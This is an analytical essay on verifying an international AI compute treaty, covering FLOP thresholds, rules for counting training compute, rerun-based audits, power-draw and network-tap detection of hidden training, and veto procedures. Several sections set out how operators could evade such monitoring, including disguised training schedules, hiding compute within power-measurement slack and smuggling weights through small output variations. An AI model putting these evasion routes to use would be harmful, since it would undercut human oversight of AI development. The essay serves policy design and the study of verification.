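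Article IV sets no deadline for the inspectors' answer, so a government that wanted to slow a rival's permitted research could leave the request unanswered. Automatic approval if the inspectors don't answer within a fixed period, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for its schedules, would be risky here because one overlooked request could let a dangerous run begin. It would be safer to require an answer within, say, 30 days and written reasons for a refusal. Scher and colleagues would probably accept some delay for the sake of caution, but not all companies and their governments would.

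Koopmanschap and Barten find approval before training in four of the eight proposals they compare. Besides the MIRI draft, these are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and a report on verification by Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford, which names no threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* relies on licences in the chips' firmware instead. The limits in the drafts that have them, as Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate them, are far apart:

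| Proposal | Approval, licence or monitoring above | Ban above | Hardware speed that triggers oversight | Hardware speed banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 16 H100-equivalents | None |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | None | 10^25 FLOP | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^17 FLOP/s | 10^19 FLOP/s |
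| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP/s | 10^20 FLOP/s |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would allow every run known in 2026, since the largest used about half that. Scher and colleagues set their limit at 10^24 FLOP, which by their count 50 to 100 models had already exceeded by mid-2025. The drafts' limits differ because of a disagreement about how small a run can be and still be dangerous.

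Limits on hardware speed deserve more attention than they usually get because they set the shortest time in which anyone can finish a training run. A cluster running continuously at the 10^19 FLOP/s allowed in *A Narrow Path* needs about 12 days to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than three years to reach 10^27. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same runs take 28 hours and 116 days. Under the lower speed limit, a government notified on the first day of a run would still have time to inspect it. The EU Act has no speed limit, which is the main reason its two-week deadline for notification looks generous.

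### What counts as one run

A FLOP threshold needs a clear rule for counting operations. The MIRI draft defines a training run as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters, including large searches for good settings if they update parameters. The developer must count either the operations it performed or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher, so changing the number format does not help it get under the limit. A run of 10^24 operations on 8-bit numbers counts as 10^24, although the 16-bit equivalent is only half as much. A run of 6 × 10^23 operations on 32-bit numbers counts as 1.2 × 10^24 and breaks the ban.

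The stages of training cause more trouble. After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They may also train on synthetic data, which is text written by another model. Both involve a great deal of computing that produces text without changing any parameters. Suppose a developer spends its compute as follows:

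- 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training
- 2 × 10^24 on having an older model write synthetic data
- 2.5 × 10^24 on the new model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning
- 0.5 × 10^24 on updating the parameters after those attempts

| Counting rule | Total | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6 × 10^24 | No |
| Every step that changes parameters | 6.5 × 10^24 | No |
| The same, plus the attempts in reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^24 | No |
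| The same, plus writing the synthetic data | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |

The EU would use the last rule, because the Act's preamble counts everything meant to improve a model's abilities before release, including pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning. California's law adds the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original run, but does not mention synthetic data. Under the MIRI definition, the synthetic data would probably not count, because generating text does not optimise anything, and it is unclear whether the attempts would count. If the developer did everything at a tenth of the scale, whether its model broke the draft's ban at 10^24 would depend on the same question.

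The broad rule seems better for an agreement, because a developer can move work from one stage to another. If generating synthetic data didn't count toward the limit, a company near its limit would pre-train less and generate more data. But under the broad rule, inspectors would have to trace work that may have happened months earlier, on other chips or at another company.

The MIRI draft does not state whether successive training runs on the same model are counted together. Sixteen H100s can do just under 10^22 FLOP in a week, too little to require a report. A developer that trained an existing model this way every week for a year would use 5 × 10^23 FLOP, five times the draft's limit for post-training. California and the EU count the total for each model rather than each run, and an agreement should do the same.

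Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing. Suppose two teams each copy a base model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP and add 8 × 10^22 FLOP of post-training, which the MIRI draft allows if inspectors approve. Each copy then totals 9.8 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the draft's limit of 10^24. If the teams merge their copies, the compute that went into the merged model is 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the limit. Adding the two copies' totals would give 1.96 × 10^24 because it counts the base model twice, while counting only one copy would leave out the other team's post-training. The correct total can be calculated from a register only if it records which model each one was derived from.

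In distillation, a small model learns by imitating the outputs of a large one, and may acquire much of its ability with a small fraction of the compute. If the large model's training compute counted towards the small model's total, anyone who distilled a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would break every cap in the proposals except the two at 10^27. The rule would also be hard to limit, because so much text on the web now comes from AI. If none of that compute counted, distillation would be the obvious way around the agreement. A workable compromise is to count the compute spent on producing the outputs and require the developer to declare which model it deliberately imitated, so that inspectors can object to the source rather than the size of the run.

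Under the MIRI draft, training an existing model further counts as post-training and must stay below 10^23 FLOP. Training a new model to imitate the existing one (distillation) counts as pre-training, which has a limit of 10^24 FLOP. The Technical Body can close this gap by leaving distillation off the whitelist, but many harmless small models depend on the technique.

### When a run outgrows its estimate

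A developer may extend a training run because the model is still improving, or train the model further months later after seeing how customers use it. The EU's rule covers both cases by requiring the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that total training compute will pass 10^25 FLOP. Under the EU's guidelines, a second company that modifies the model normally takes on the original developer's duties if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

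Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body would approve a set of small changes in advance, and the developer would report each change when making it. A party that discovers an unapproved run above a threshold must report it and halt it until the Technical Body agrees that it may resume. The draft has no rule for a run that the inspectors approved at 3 × 10^23 FLOP and that reaches 9 × 10^23, which is three times the approved size but still below the ban threshold.

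If a developer waited until its compute estimate ran out to request more, inspectors would often have too little time to respond. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a run of 10^24 FLOP lasts 28 hours, so a developer that applied for an extension with 30% of the work left would give inspectors about eight hours to reply. Inspectors could instead approve a compute ceiling and require the run to stop there, whatever the reason for the overshoot. Developers would then request ceilings well above their needs, and many would request something just under 10^24 FLOP. The agreement would do better to require an honest estimate as well as a ceiling, and to have inspectors scrutinize more closely developers whose runs regularly end far above their estimates.

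A harder case is a model that its developer keeps training while people use it, because the training has no final total. The agreement could set a yearly allowance for updates, possibly starting with the EU's figure of one third, and require a new declaration once the developer had used it up. The next section covers how inspectors could tell whether the chips were doing the declared amount of work.

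### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Outside evaluators who work in a laboratory every day could learn of a run before anyone drafts a notice. Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every leading company give such evaluators lasting access much like that of its own employees. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training pipelines as well as finished models. He cites banking as a precedent, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal, including desks, badges and company laptops for the evaluators (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same (Anderson Morris, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI companies to slow down development*).

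Evaluators of this kind would be well placed to settle questions about counting, because they could see the synthetic data, the abandoned runs and a model's ancestry, and could ask the engineers why a total had grown. They could also date a decision to train more easily than a regulator could, because they might have been on site when the developer made it.

thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that the companies have let evaluators in but have so far not given them the promised full access of employees, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. Agreeing on such access would be much harder between rival states. A company can choose an evaluator it trusts, such as the American non-profit METR, which Amodei suggests. China would not rely on METR's word about an American laboratory, and neither government would readily give the other's nationals a laptop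 with access to its leading company's network. The MIRI draft's inspectors need less access, since they look at one proposed run on site under supervision, but they would also learn less about what the company had left out.

Amodei's position has moved closer to control before training. In June he wanted compulsory tests for models above a compute threshold, with government power to block their release. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law that would also require embedded evaluators. According to Diario TI, companies would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a leading model, and regulators could block training as well as release. Amodei also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one. Congress has adopted none of these proposals. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic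 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI outright.

Amodei would rather set limits by what a model can do than by the compute used to train it. Under his proposal, a qualified agency would choose the levels of capability beyond which training must stop unless safety had improved to match. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the aim as controlling when developers may build AIs above a given capability. Capability limits are attractive because they address what people fear and would not need lowering every time algorithms improved.

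Scher and colleagues would also prefer a capability limit but settled for FLOP, because a developer can state a run's FLOP on the first day but not the model's future abilities. Whether a run continues can still depend on capability, since inspectors can test checkpoints during training and the MIRI draft lets the Technical Body pause a run on those grounds. On a very large cluster, the testers would have to work quickly, or the developer would have to stop at agreed points and wait for them.

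## How could inspectors check that the declared run is the one taking place?

A developer whose run has been approved still controls the chips, so it could train a different model from the one it declared or add an undeclared run. Inspectors can check the declaration by rerunning parts of the declared work, but the tools for finding undeclared work are newer and less reliable.

### Training transcripts and reruns

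The most complete scheme for checking a declared run is still the one that Shavit published in 2023. Training keeps changing a model's parameters, so the numbers in a chip's memory at any moment depend on everything the run has done so far. The scheme uses them as a fingerprint:

1. At random moments, on average once every ten days in Shavit's example, the firmware briefly freezes the chip and copies its part of the model to the developer's storage. It also records a hash, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered the copy. The timing is random because a developer who knew it could swap in false parameters.
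2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run. It contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching copy and the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. Inspectors choose pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They load the earlier one, repeat the training steps that followed and compare the result with the later one.
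6. If the results agree closely, inspectors use the transcript to check the run's size, data and methods against the rules.

The reruns would take place on a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The developer would first hand over only hashes of the transcript, then load the real files inside the cluster, so the inspectors would learn whether the checks succeeded without seeing the model or the data. Baker and colleagues list building such clusters among the tasks still to do.

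Inspectors need to rerun only a sample, because the developer cannot know which segments they will choose. If a share *p* of the segments is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Share of segments that are false | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked | 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
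| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, could be cut into 10,000 segments, each of which would take one H100 about 28 hours to rerun. If the developer has lied about the data in 1% of the segments, inspectors have to check about 300 to be 95% sure of finding out. That takes 3% of the run's compute, or three and a half days on 100 H100s. The full run takes 28 hours on 10,000 H100s, so to get answers before it ended, inspectors would need about 300 chips of their own for every 10,000 they monitored. Shavit expects that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

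The table assumes that a false segment always fails the check, which nobody has proved. Researchers have defeated an earlier version of the method, and a government might be willing to use more compute to fake a transcript than the forbidden run itself needs. Shavit proposes that the chips log a hash of the settings and the data order when the run starts, before the developer can know what the later copies will contain. Every run would also have to start from parameters produced by a known random-number generator, so that nobody could present one long run as several short ones. Shavit leaves a provably secure method to future research, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting faked code and data as an open problem.

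The scheme also requires many inspectors if the limit is low. Shavit estimated that detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end, with 90% probability, would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300.

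### Whether a rerun gives the same answer

Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the hardware and software. According to *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), these differences can accumulate over a training run until an honest rerun produces different parameters. However, *SciCheck* (2026) reports that a few training steps from an agreed starting point are reproducible apart from rounding noise. Inspectors could therefore rerun a few steps and accept any result within a small tolerance, but a developer might use that tolerance to hide a change.

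Inspectors who rerun inference to check it may not need to allow for small numerical differences. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reran language models with unmodified software and got results identical to the last bit. The reruns had to use the same chip type, software versions, division of work among chips and number of requests processed together. Some compressed models were exceptions because their software adds partial results in whatever order they arrive.

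Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that predicts how Nvidia's chips round numbers. Its results exactly matched those of four types of Nvidia chip, including all 71 million intermediate numbers in one test. Inspectors could therefore check a rival's work without owning its chips. Cankaya estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors would be enough for random checks on a large inference service.

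These results do not yet extend to training. Some common training software adds numbers in an unpredictable order, though alternatives exist and leading developers already prefer them. Cankaya did not attempt an exact rerun of a training segment on different hardware, which is the experiment that matters most for an agreement.

### Six layers of verification

Reruns cannot reveal a run that the developer left out of its declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check declared work and expose undeclared work without the others:

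| Layer | What inspectors could learn from it alone | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Which code, data and models the chips used | Inspectors may not trust the chip's maker, and older chips may need replacing | Some features are common, but checking whole workloads is unsolved |
| Network taps | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips | Taps and methods of analysis need development |
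| Physical sensors, combined with reruns | Whether declared work is genuine and adds up to what the chips did | Inspectors need trusted clusters and must detect fakes | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees know about violations | Few people may know, and they may be loyal | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Accomplices may lie well | Nearly ready |
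| National intelligence | Undeclared projects and sites | Other countries cannot easily check the findings | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues designed the layers for projects that occupy thousands of chips for months. Such projects have many employees and last long enough for one of them to come forward. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips would finish before anyone could arrange an interview, so under the MIRI draft the layers that rely on people would mostly uncover violations after the run had ended.

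The first layer depends heavily on confidential computing, which combines signed reports of a chip's software with encryption of the data the chip is processing. Researchers have apparently not yet tested whether confidential computing can expose a disguised training run when a hostile government owns the chip. They have done much more work on sensors.

### Recognising training by its power draw

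In a large training run, the chips all compute at the same time and then exchange their results, so the power draw of the whole cluster rises and falls about once a second. Chips that serve users handle requests that begin and end at different times, so their power draw has no such regular pattern.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use. The study recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and trained a program to recognise training. Collecting the readings adds no overhead, and they contain no part of the model or data. However, they are reported by the operator's software, so the operator could falsify them unless chipmakers add a tamper-proof way to read them.

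Inspectors could avoid this problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a newer chip than the H100. They recorded the sensor's readings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work.

Both pairs of researchers taught their programs with examples of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a program only to recordings of permitted work on an H200, so that it flagged anything that did not resemble them. Kimpson then tested it on recordings of training, some of it disguised. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre metered at the building's main supply, where one cheap meter could cover many chips.

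| Test | Data | Result on undisguised work | Result on disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in readings, nine types of chip | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% accuracy on the hardest cases |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 five-second recordings from one chip | 97% classified correctly | At least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours of recordings from one chip | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 hidden episodes caught, typically within 3 seconds |
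| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole data centre | At least 96% of runs caught within five minutes | 87% caught within a day for the best disguise |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their hardest disguise to at least 98% by adding a rule aimed at it, but inspectors could write such a rule only after seeing the disguise. The disguises they tried also cut training speed by 28 to 69%. In the data-centre study, the schedules that hid best needed 93 to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. That much extra compute would stretch a 28-hour run to between two and four days, giving inspectors more time to notice it.

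False alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from the accuracy figures. If each chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours on average, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. Kimpson's estimate of the false alarm rate is based on a single alarm, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. Inspectors could choose to respond only when many chips raised the alarm together, as they would in a large training run, but nobody has tested this on a cluster. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate without assuming a violation.

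Kimpson's method also depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to witness the recording and occasionally run known training on the chips to check that the monitor still caught it.

A program that has learned from examples may fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of training, or training on an unfamiliar chip. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, programs that had learned from one data-centre chip usually worked on another, but those that had learned from consumer chips were often wrong more than half the time on data-centre chips. Kimpson's method could flag a training method that nobody had seen before, because it relies only on recordings of permitted work. But inspectors would have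 to make those recordings on each new type of chip, so they would need access to the optical accelerator before its owner starts using it.

### How much hidden work a power meter would miss

Inspectors could also subtract the electricity that the declared work should have consumed from the total and check whether enough is left for another run. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden computation such a check could miss. The check is difficult because the energy an operation uses varies with the number format, the values in the calculation and the chip's clock speed, all of which the operator controls.

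Kimpson and colleagues measured these variations on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a verifier with only the power reading and the declared number format could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's full capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a theoretical bound, but in a test the researchers hid work equal to 41% of capacity. The bound would fall to 34% if inspectors reran the declared work to measure its energy use, and to 5.9% if they could also assume that the hidden work resembled a real language model and that the chip was never cold.

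If the same shares held for 10,000 H100s, hidden work could reach 10^24 FLOP in one day at a share of 1.16, about three and a half days at 0.34 and 20 days at 0.059. The 0.34 and 0.059 bounds also require inspectors to know the chips' clock speed, which they can't reliably determine with any method available today. Without it, reruns hardly improve on the power reading alone. Power accounting could therefore support an agreement with a cap of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP much better than it could support the MIRI draft.

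### Network taps, slower links and inspectors on site

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a network tap, a device that copies the data passing along a cable. The tap would sit on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world and send inspectors a hash of everything that passes. The operator would keep the data itself. Inspectors could later demand any part of it, check it against the hash and rerun the work that produced it. An optical splitter would let the operator confirm that only hashes reach the inspectors.

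The design protects secrets well and should be cheap. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device, which they have not built, would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Their tap would miss training that takes place entirely inside the data centre, since it is designed to stop the results from getting out unnoticed. It might not always succeed, because an operator could hide information in small variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, the operator of a service with 200,000 chips could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in less than three days. Exact reruns would remove most of this opportunity.

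Taps on the cables between the chips would give inspectors much stronger evidence of training, but they would also expose much more, because the data they copy can reveal the model. Only a trusted cluster could analyse that data. According to Baker and colleagues, how to use it to prove that a cluster did only the declared work is still an unsolved problem.

Inspectors could instead make forbidden training impractical by slowing the links between groups of chips. Networking equipment outside the chips could enforce the limit without inspectors seeing any code. The slower links would also hold back permitted training, so a data centre would have to divide its chips between training and inference in advance. The MIRI draft would also let the Technical Body limit the speed of the chips themselves. At a tenth of their normal speed, 10,000 H100s would need 12 days instead of 28 hours to reach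 10^24 FLOP, but the operator would lose nine-tenths of the computing power it had paid for.

The draft also allows limits on number formats, but these limits would be much less useful. Scher and Thiergart doubt that number format reliably distinguishes training from inference, since developers have trained large models with 8-bit numbers.

On-site inspection is available now. Inspectors can count chips, watch for new cables and cut the power, but they cannot tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. They would also inevitably learn about the building and its equipment. They would mainly be useful for protecting the other methods, by guarding the sensors and trusted clusters and witnessing the recordings that Kimpson's method needs.

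### Training that looks like inference

Most of these methods rely on training and inference looking different. That difference is less reliable in reinforcement learning, because the model's attempts at tasks are inference. In the previous section's example, the attempts took five times as much compute as the updates that followed, so five-sixths of the reinforcement learning compute would have looked like inference to any monitor.

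In reinforcement learning, a developer may also use separate chips for the model's attempts and for the updates. An inspector measuring a chip used for the attempts would correctly identify inference, even though the chip was doing part of a training run. None of the studies that tested power monitoring lists reinforcement learning among its workloads.

Inspectors would have to look at how the chips work together. In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate the model's attempts at tasks regularly receive updated parameters, whereas a model serving customers stays the same for days or weeks. These chips also send the text they produce to other chips instead of to customers. Taps inside the cluster could reveal both patterns. Inspectors could also monitor whether the parameters in a chip's memory change, using a method that Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 would take less than three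 years to develop.

Reinforcement learning also complicates the transcript, because the model generates its own data during the run and the developer cannot fix the data order at the start, as Shavit proposes. The developer could instead record a hash of each batch of attempts as the model produces it, and inspectors could then rerun a sample of the attempts. Cankaya's results are encouraging here because generating the attempts is inference, which inspectors can already repeat exactly. They would still have to check the model updates with the less precise methods used for training. Before the run, the developer could declare the starting model, the tasks, the method and the total compute, but not the data.

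The growth of ordinary inference also makes undeclared training easier to hide, because the more legitimate work a cluster does, the harder it is to estimate how much power that work should have used. An agreement could require operators to keep inference and training in separate buildings, where an unexpected rhythm in power use would be easier to notice. Companies that move chips between the two as demand changes would resist this rule.

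### When the checks are not good enough

Article VII of the MIRI draft requires continuous verification of chip use at every declared facility. It allows the Technical Body to use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, on-chip mechanisms, workload declarations, and workload reruns at its own facility. If the Technical Body concludes that these methods cannot provide enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors or approved devices must continuously verify that they stay off.

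Under this default, the operator gains nothing by delaying. Under most agreements, a government that obstructs inspectors can continue the disputed activity while the sides argue. Article VII instead gives an operator whose chips nobody knows how to monitor a reason to help develop a method, because the chips earn nothing until one exists. The rule also covers new hardware without anyone having to update a list, as long as it is in a declared facility.

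Verifying that a chip is off is much easier than verifying what it does. But the chip has to be disconnected from its power supply, because an idle chip still uses power. Kimpson and colleagues found that an idle A100 could draw from 63 to 96 watts, a range that could hide a little computing. Once the power is cut, inspectors need only a meter that reads zero, a seal on the cable and occasional visits to check that the chips are still there.

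If the Technical Body applied the default strictly today, it would have to shut down services that millions of people use. On current evidence, it could not rule out a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP at a busy data centre with 10,000 H100s, and most of the world's AI computing takes place in data centres at least that large. It could keep some services running by slowing the links between chips, though this would hinder permitted training at those data centres, or it could accept weaker assurance than the text seems to require. A higher cap on training would ease the problem, because a hidden run would need more time or more chips and inspectors would be more likely to notice it.

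## Who would decide that something new is covered, and would states accept it?

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the Coalition Technical Body would judge whether a data centre's monitoring is good enough and propose any change to what the agreement covers. Article III gives the final decision to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the Technical Body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall them.

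The Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the Technical Body. Three procedures follow from this:

- The Technical Body can change technical definitions and monitoring methods unless the United States or China vetoes the change. The draft sets no deadline for a veto, so nobody could be sure when a change had become final.
- If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP limits, the size of a covered cluster or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts thirty days. It then needs the Council's approval, so it lapses if either government refuses or fails to answer.
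- The Council can amend the main text by consensus. The amendment binds every party, and no other country has to ratify it.

Other countries may suggest amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join the Council's discussions if invited. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could act quickly.

### A chip that trains better than its rating

The draft would restrict research on faster or more efficient AI chips, and on better ways of making them, to make surprises rare. The Technical Body would class each such project as banned or controlled and could review the controlled ones. The designers of an optical accelerator for AI would therefore have to show the Technical Body their work years before any customer used the chip, but a chip that nobody designed for AI would be harder to handle.

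Suppose a company sells an optical processor for simulating airflow, and inspectors rate a rack of them at 15 H100-equivalents, just under the size the agreement covers. Two years later, when universities and engineering firms own several hundred racks, a programmer finds that the processors train language models 20 times as fast as the rating implies. Each rack is now equivalent to 300 H100s. At 50% utilisation, it reaches 10^22 FLOP in nine hours and the banned 10^24 in 39 days.

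Article IX requires each party to set up a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries of this kind, and the reports go to the Technical Body. If the programmer uses it, events might run as follows:

| Day | What happens | Position of the racks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The report arrives, and the Director-General lowers the limit on cluster size | Covered at once, but still in undeclared buildings |
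| 14 | Owners who gave notice on day 0 can start moving racks, if the Technical Body approves | Monitored once they reach a declared facility |
| 31 | One of the two governments vetoes the change, and the old limit returns | Free to operate outside declared facilities |
| 70 | A rack that began training on day 31 passes 10^24 FLOP | In breach of the training ban, with no inspector present |

The Director-General would have trouble choosing a new limit. To protect as well as before, it would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to 0.8. A smaller cut might cover a whole rack but leave out half a rack, which does the work of 150 H100s. If the 0.8 limit applied to every kind of chip, each single H100 would immediately become a covered cluster, and so would three RTX 4090 gaming cards in one house. A limit for the optical processors alone would be better, but the text does not make clear whether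 the Director-General may set one. Correcting the processor's rating would be better still, but the Director-General cannot change ratings without waiting. The same is true of the definition of an AI chip, so the emergency power would be useless if the processor came from a factory too old to meet that definition.

A veto on day 31 would not undo everything. The ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would still apply, because it covers all hardware. Thirty days might also be long enough to compile a list of the racks. The Technical Body must share everything it learns with both Washington and Beijing, so the government that wanted the lower limit would keep any list.

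But that government could do little with it. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspect site at short notice, needs the Council's consensus, so the government that vetoed the limit could block the inspection too. The worried government could raise a formal concern, which the other must answer within five days. The next steps are sanctions and, as a last resort, what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include sabotage and military strikes. A state with credible evidence of forbidden work may begin Protective Actions before the Council has reviewed them. The draft should put more steps between a dispute over a chip's rating and a military strike.

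The draft also does not say whether the Director-General could issue the same emergency change again on day 31. If that is allowed, the thirty-day limit would have little effect, and if it is not, one government's veto would be enough to end the change. That government presumably could not dismiss the Director-General by itself, because the Council decides by consensus.

The veto causes less trouble with new training methods, because above 10^22 FLOP the draft allows only those on the Technical Body's whitelist. A government that vetoes an addition keeps the new method out of use, whereas one that vetoes a change to the chip rules keeps the chips out of monitoring. The draft could treat chips like methods by covering any fast processor, whatever the size of the cluster, until the Technical Body has measured how well it trains models. A government that vetoed the measurement would then only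 prolong the monitoring of its own companies' chips.

The veto might even defeat the rule that operators must switch off chips nobody can monitor, because a government could veto the Technical Body's finding that nobody can monitor that government's own data centre. Scher and colleagues almost certainly didn't intend this, and a sentence exempting such findings from the veto would fix it.

### Fewer decisions, or a different vote

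Parties would need fewer changes to the coverage rules if they planned for the worst case. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) assume that developers can train large models across scattered data centres with little loss and that algorithms may improve fast. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover this work too. On these assumptions, small data centres need monitoring from the start, so the parties would not have to negotiate an extension after a breakthrough in distributed training.

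Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would place simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres. A separate data centre, which both sides had checked, would run the comparisons without revealing anyone's secrets. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Somebody would still have to decide which buildings count as data centres. The racks of airflow processors would be covered only if the rooms they stood in already had the devices.

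The two works differ on how long hardware rules would stay useful, although Scher is an author of both. Harack and colleagues expect specialised chips to remain central to AI however the methods change. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues worry that another approach to AI could need far less computing, and they concede that their agreement would not be robust if such an approach succeeded. They would therefore let the Technical Body extend the research restrictions to other approaches, which makes it more important who controls that body.

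Another solution would be to change the voting rule. The European Commission can alter the AI Act's threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects, and the OPCW's conference settles disputed additions to the chemical schedules. No single government can block a change in either system. But two members cannot outvote each other, so the MIRI Council would need more members before this could work. If it grew but each member kept a veto, changes would be harder to approve. Suppose each member had an independent 80% chance of approving a change. Two members would both approve it 64% of the time, and five would all approve it only 33% of the time.

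Scher and colleagues leave the Council's final membership to negotiation. They do not expect the United States or China to join an agreement that the other could control, which seems right. Similarly, New START's joint commission could not impose new limits on either side. Both countries will probably join only if each has a veto, so the rule that applies while they disagree matters a great deal.

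### Signing up to later decisions

A government might refuse to sign because it cannot foresee what the agreement will require of it. This objection is weak for the United States and China, since either can veto any change except the thirty-day ones. It is much stronger for other countries. India or France, for example, would be accepting in advance any amendment those two agreed on, including one that changed the agreement's purposes. The IAEA's Board can also change the Additional Protocol's annexes without ratification, but the Board has 35 members, and the annexes only require states to report.

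A party may withdraw from the agreement on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, a formula that Scher and colleagues took from existing arms treaties. But the party would have to send its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad or make them unusable, and it would still be exposed to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties.

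They expect nearly all states to join anyway, partly because the United States and China are so influential and partly because parties would have access to chips that outsiders could not buy. Sanctions could persuade some of the rest. The agreement may well spread this way, but a state that joins under pressure has little reason to inspect its own companies zealously. The Council could reduce resentment without giving up much by letting a large majority of the other parties block an amendment.

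A related objection is that unelected experts would make rules without any parliament's approval. The Director-General would have limited independence, because the two governments make the appointment and can end an emergency change after a month. Domestic law is the harder problem, because an emergency limit would expire before most legislatures could pass a law to enforce it. Each party would therefore need a law that automatically adopted the Technical Body's current limits, and courts might have to punish a person for exceeding a limit that no legislator had seen. In countries where this is unconstitutional, the thirty-day power would have no practical effect.

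### Lists of targets

An enemy could use a register of covered clusters to choose targets, because it gives their locations. A government deciding whether to declare a data centre would probably remember that Iran was bombed the day after it declared the Isfahan plant, even though nothing connects the two events.

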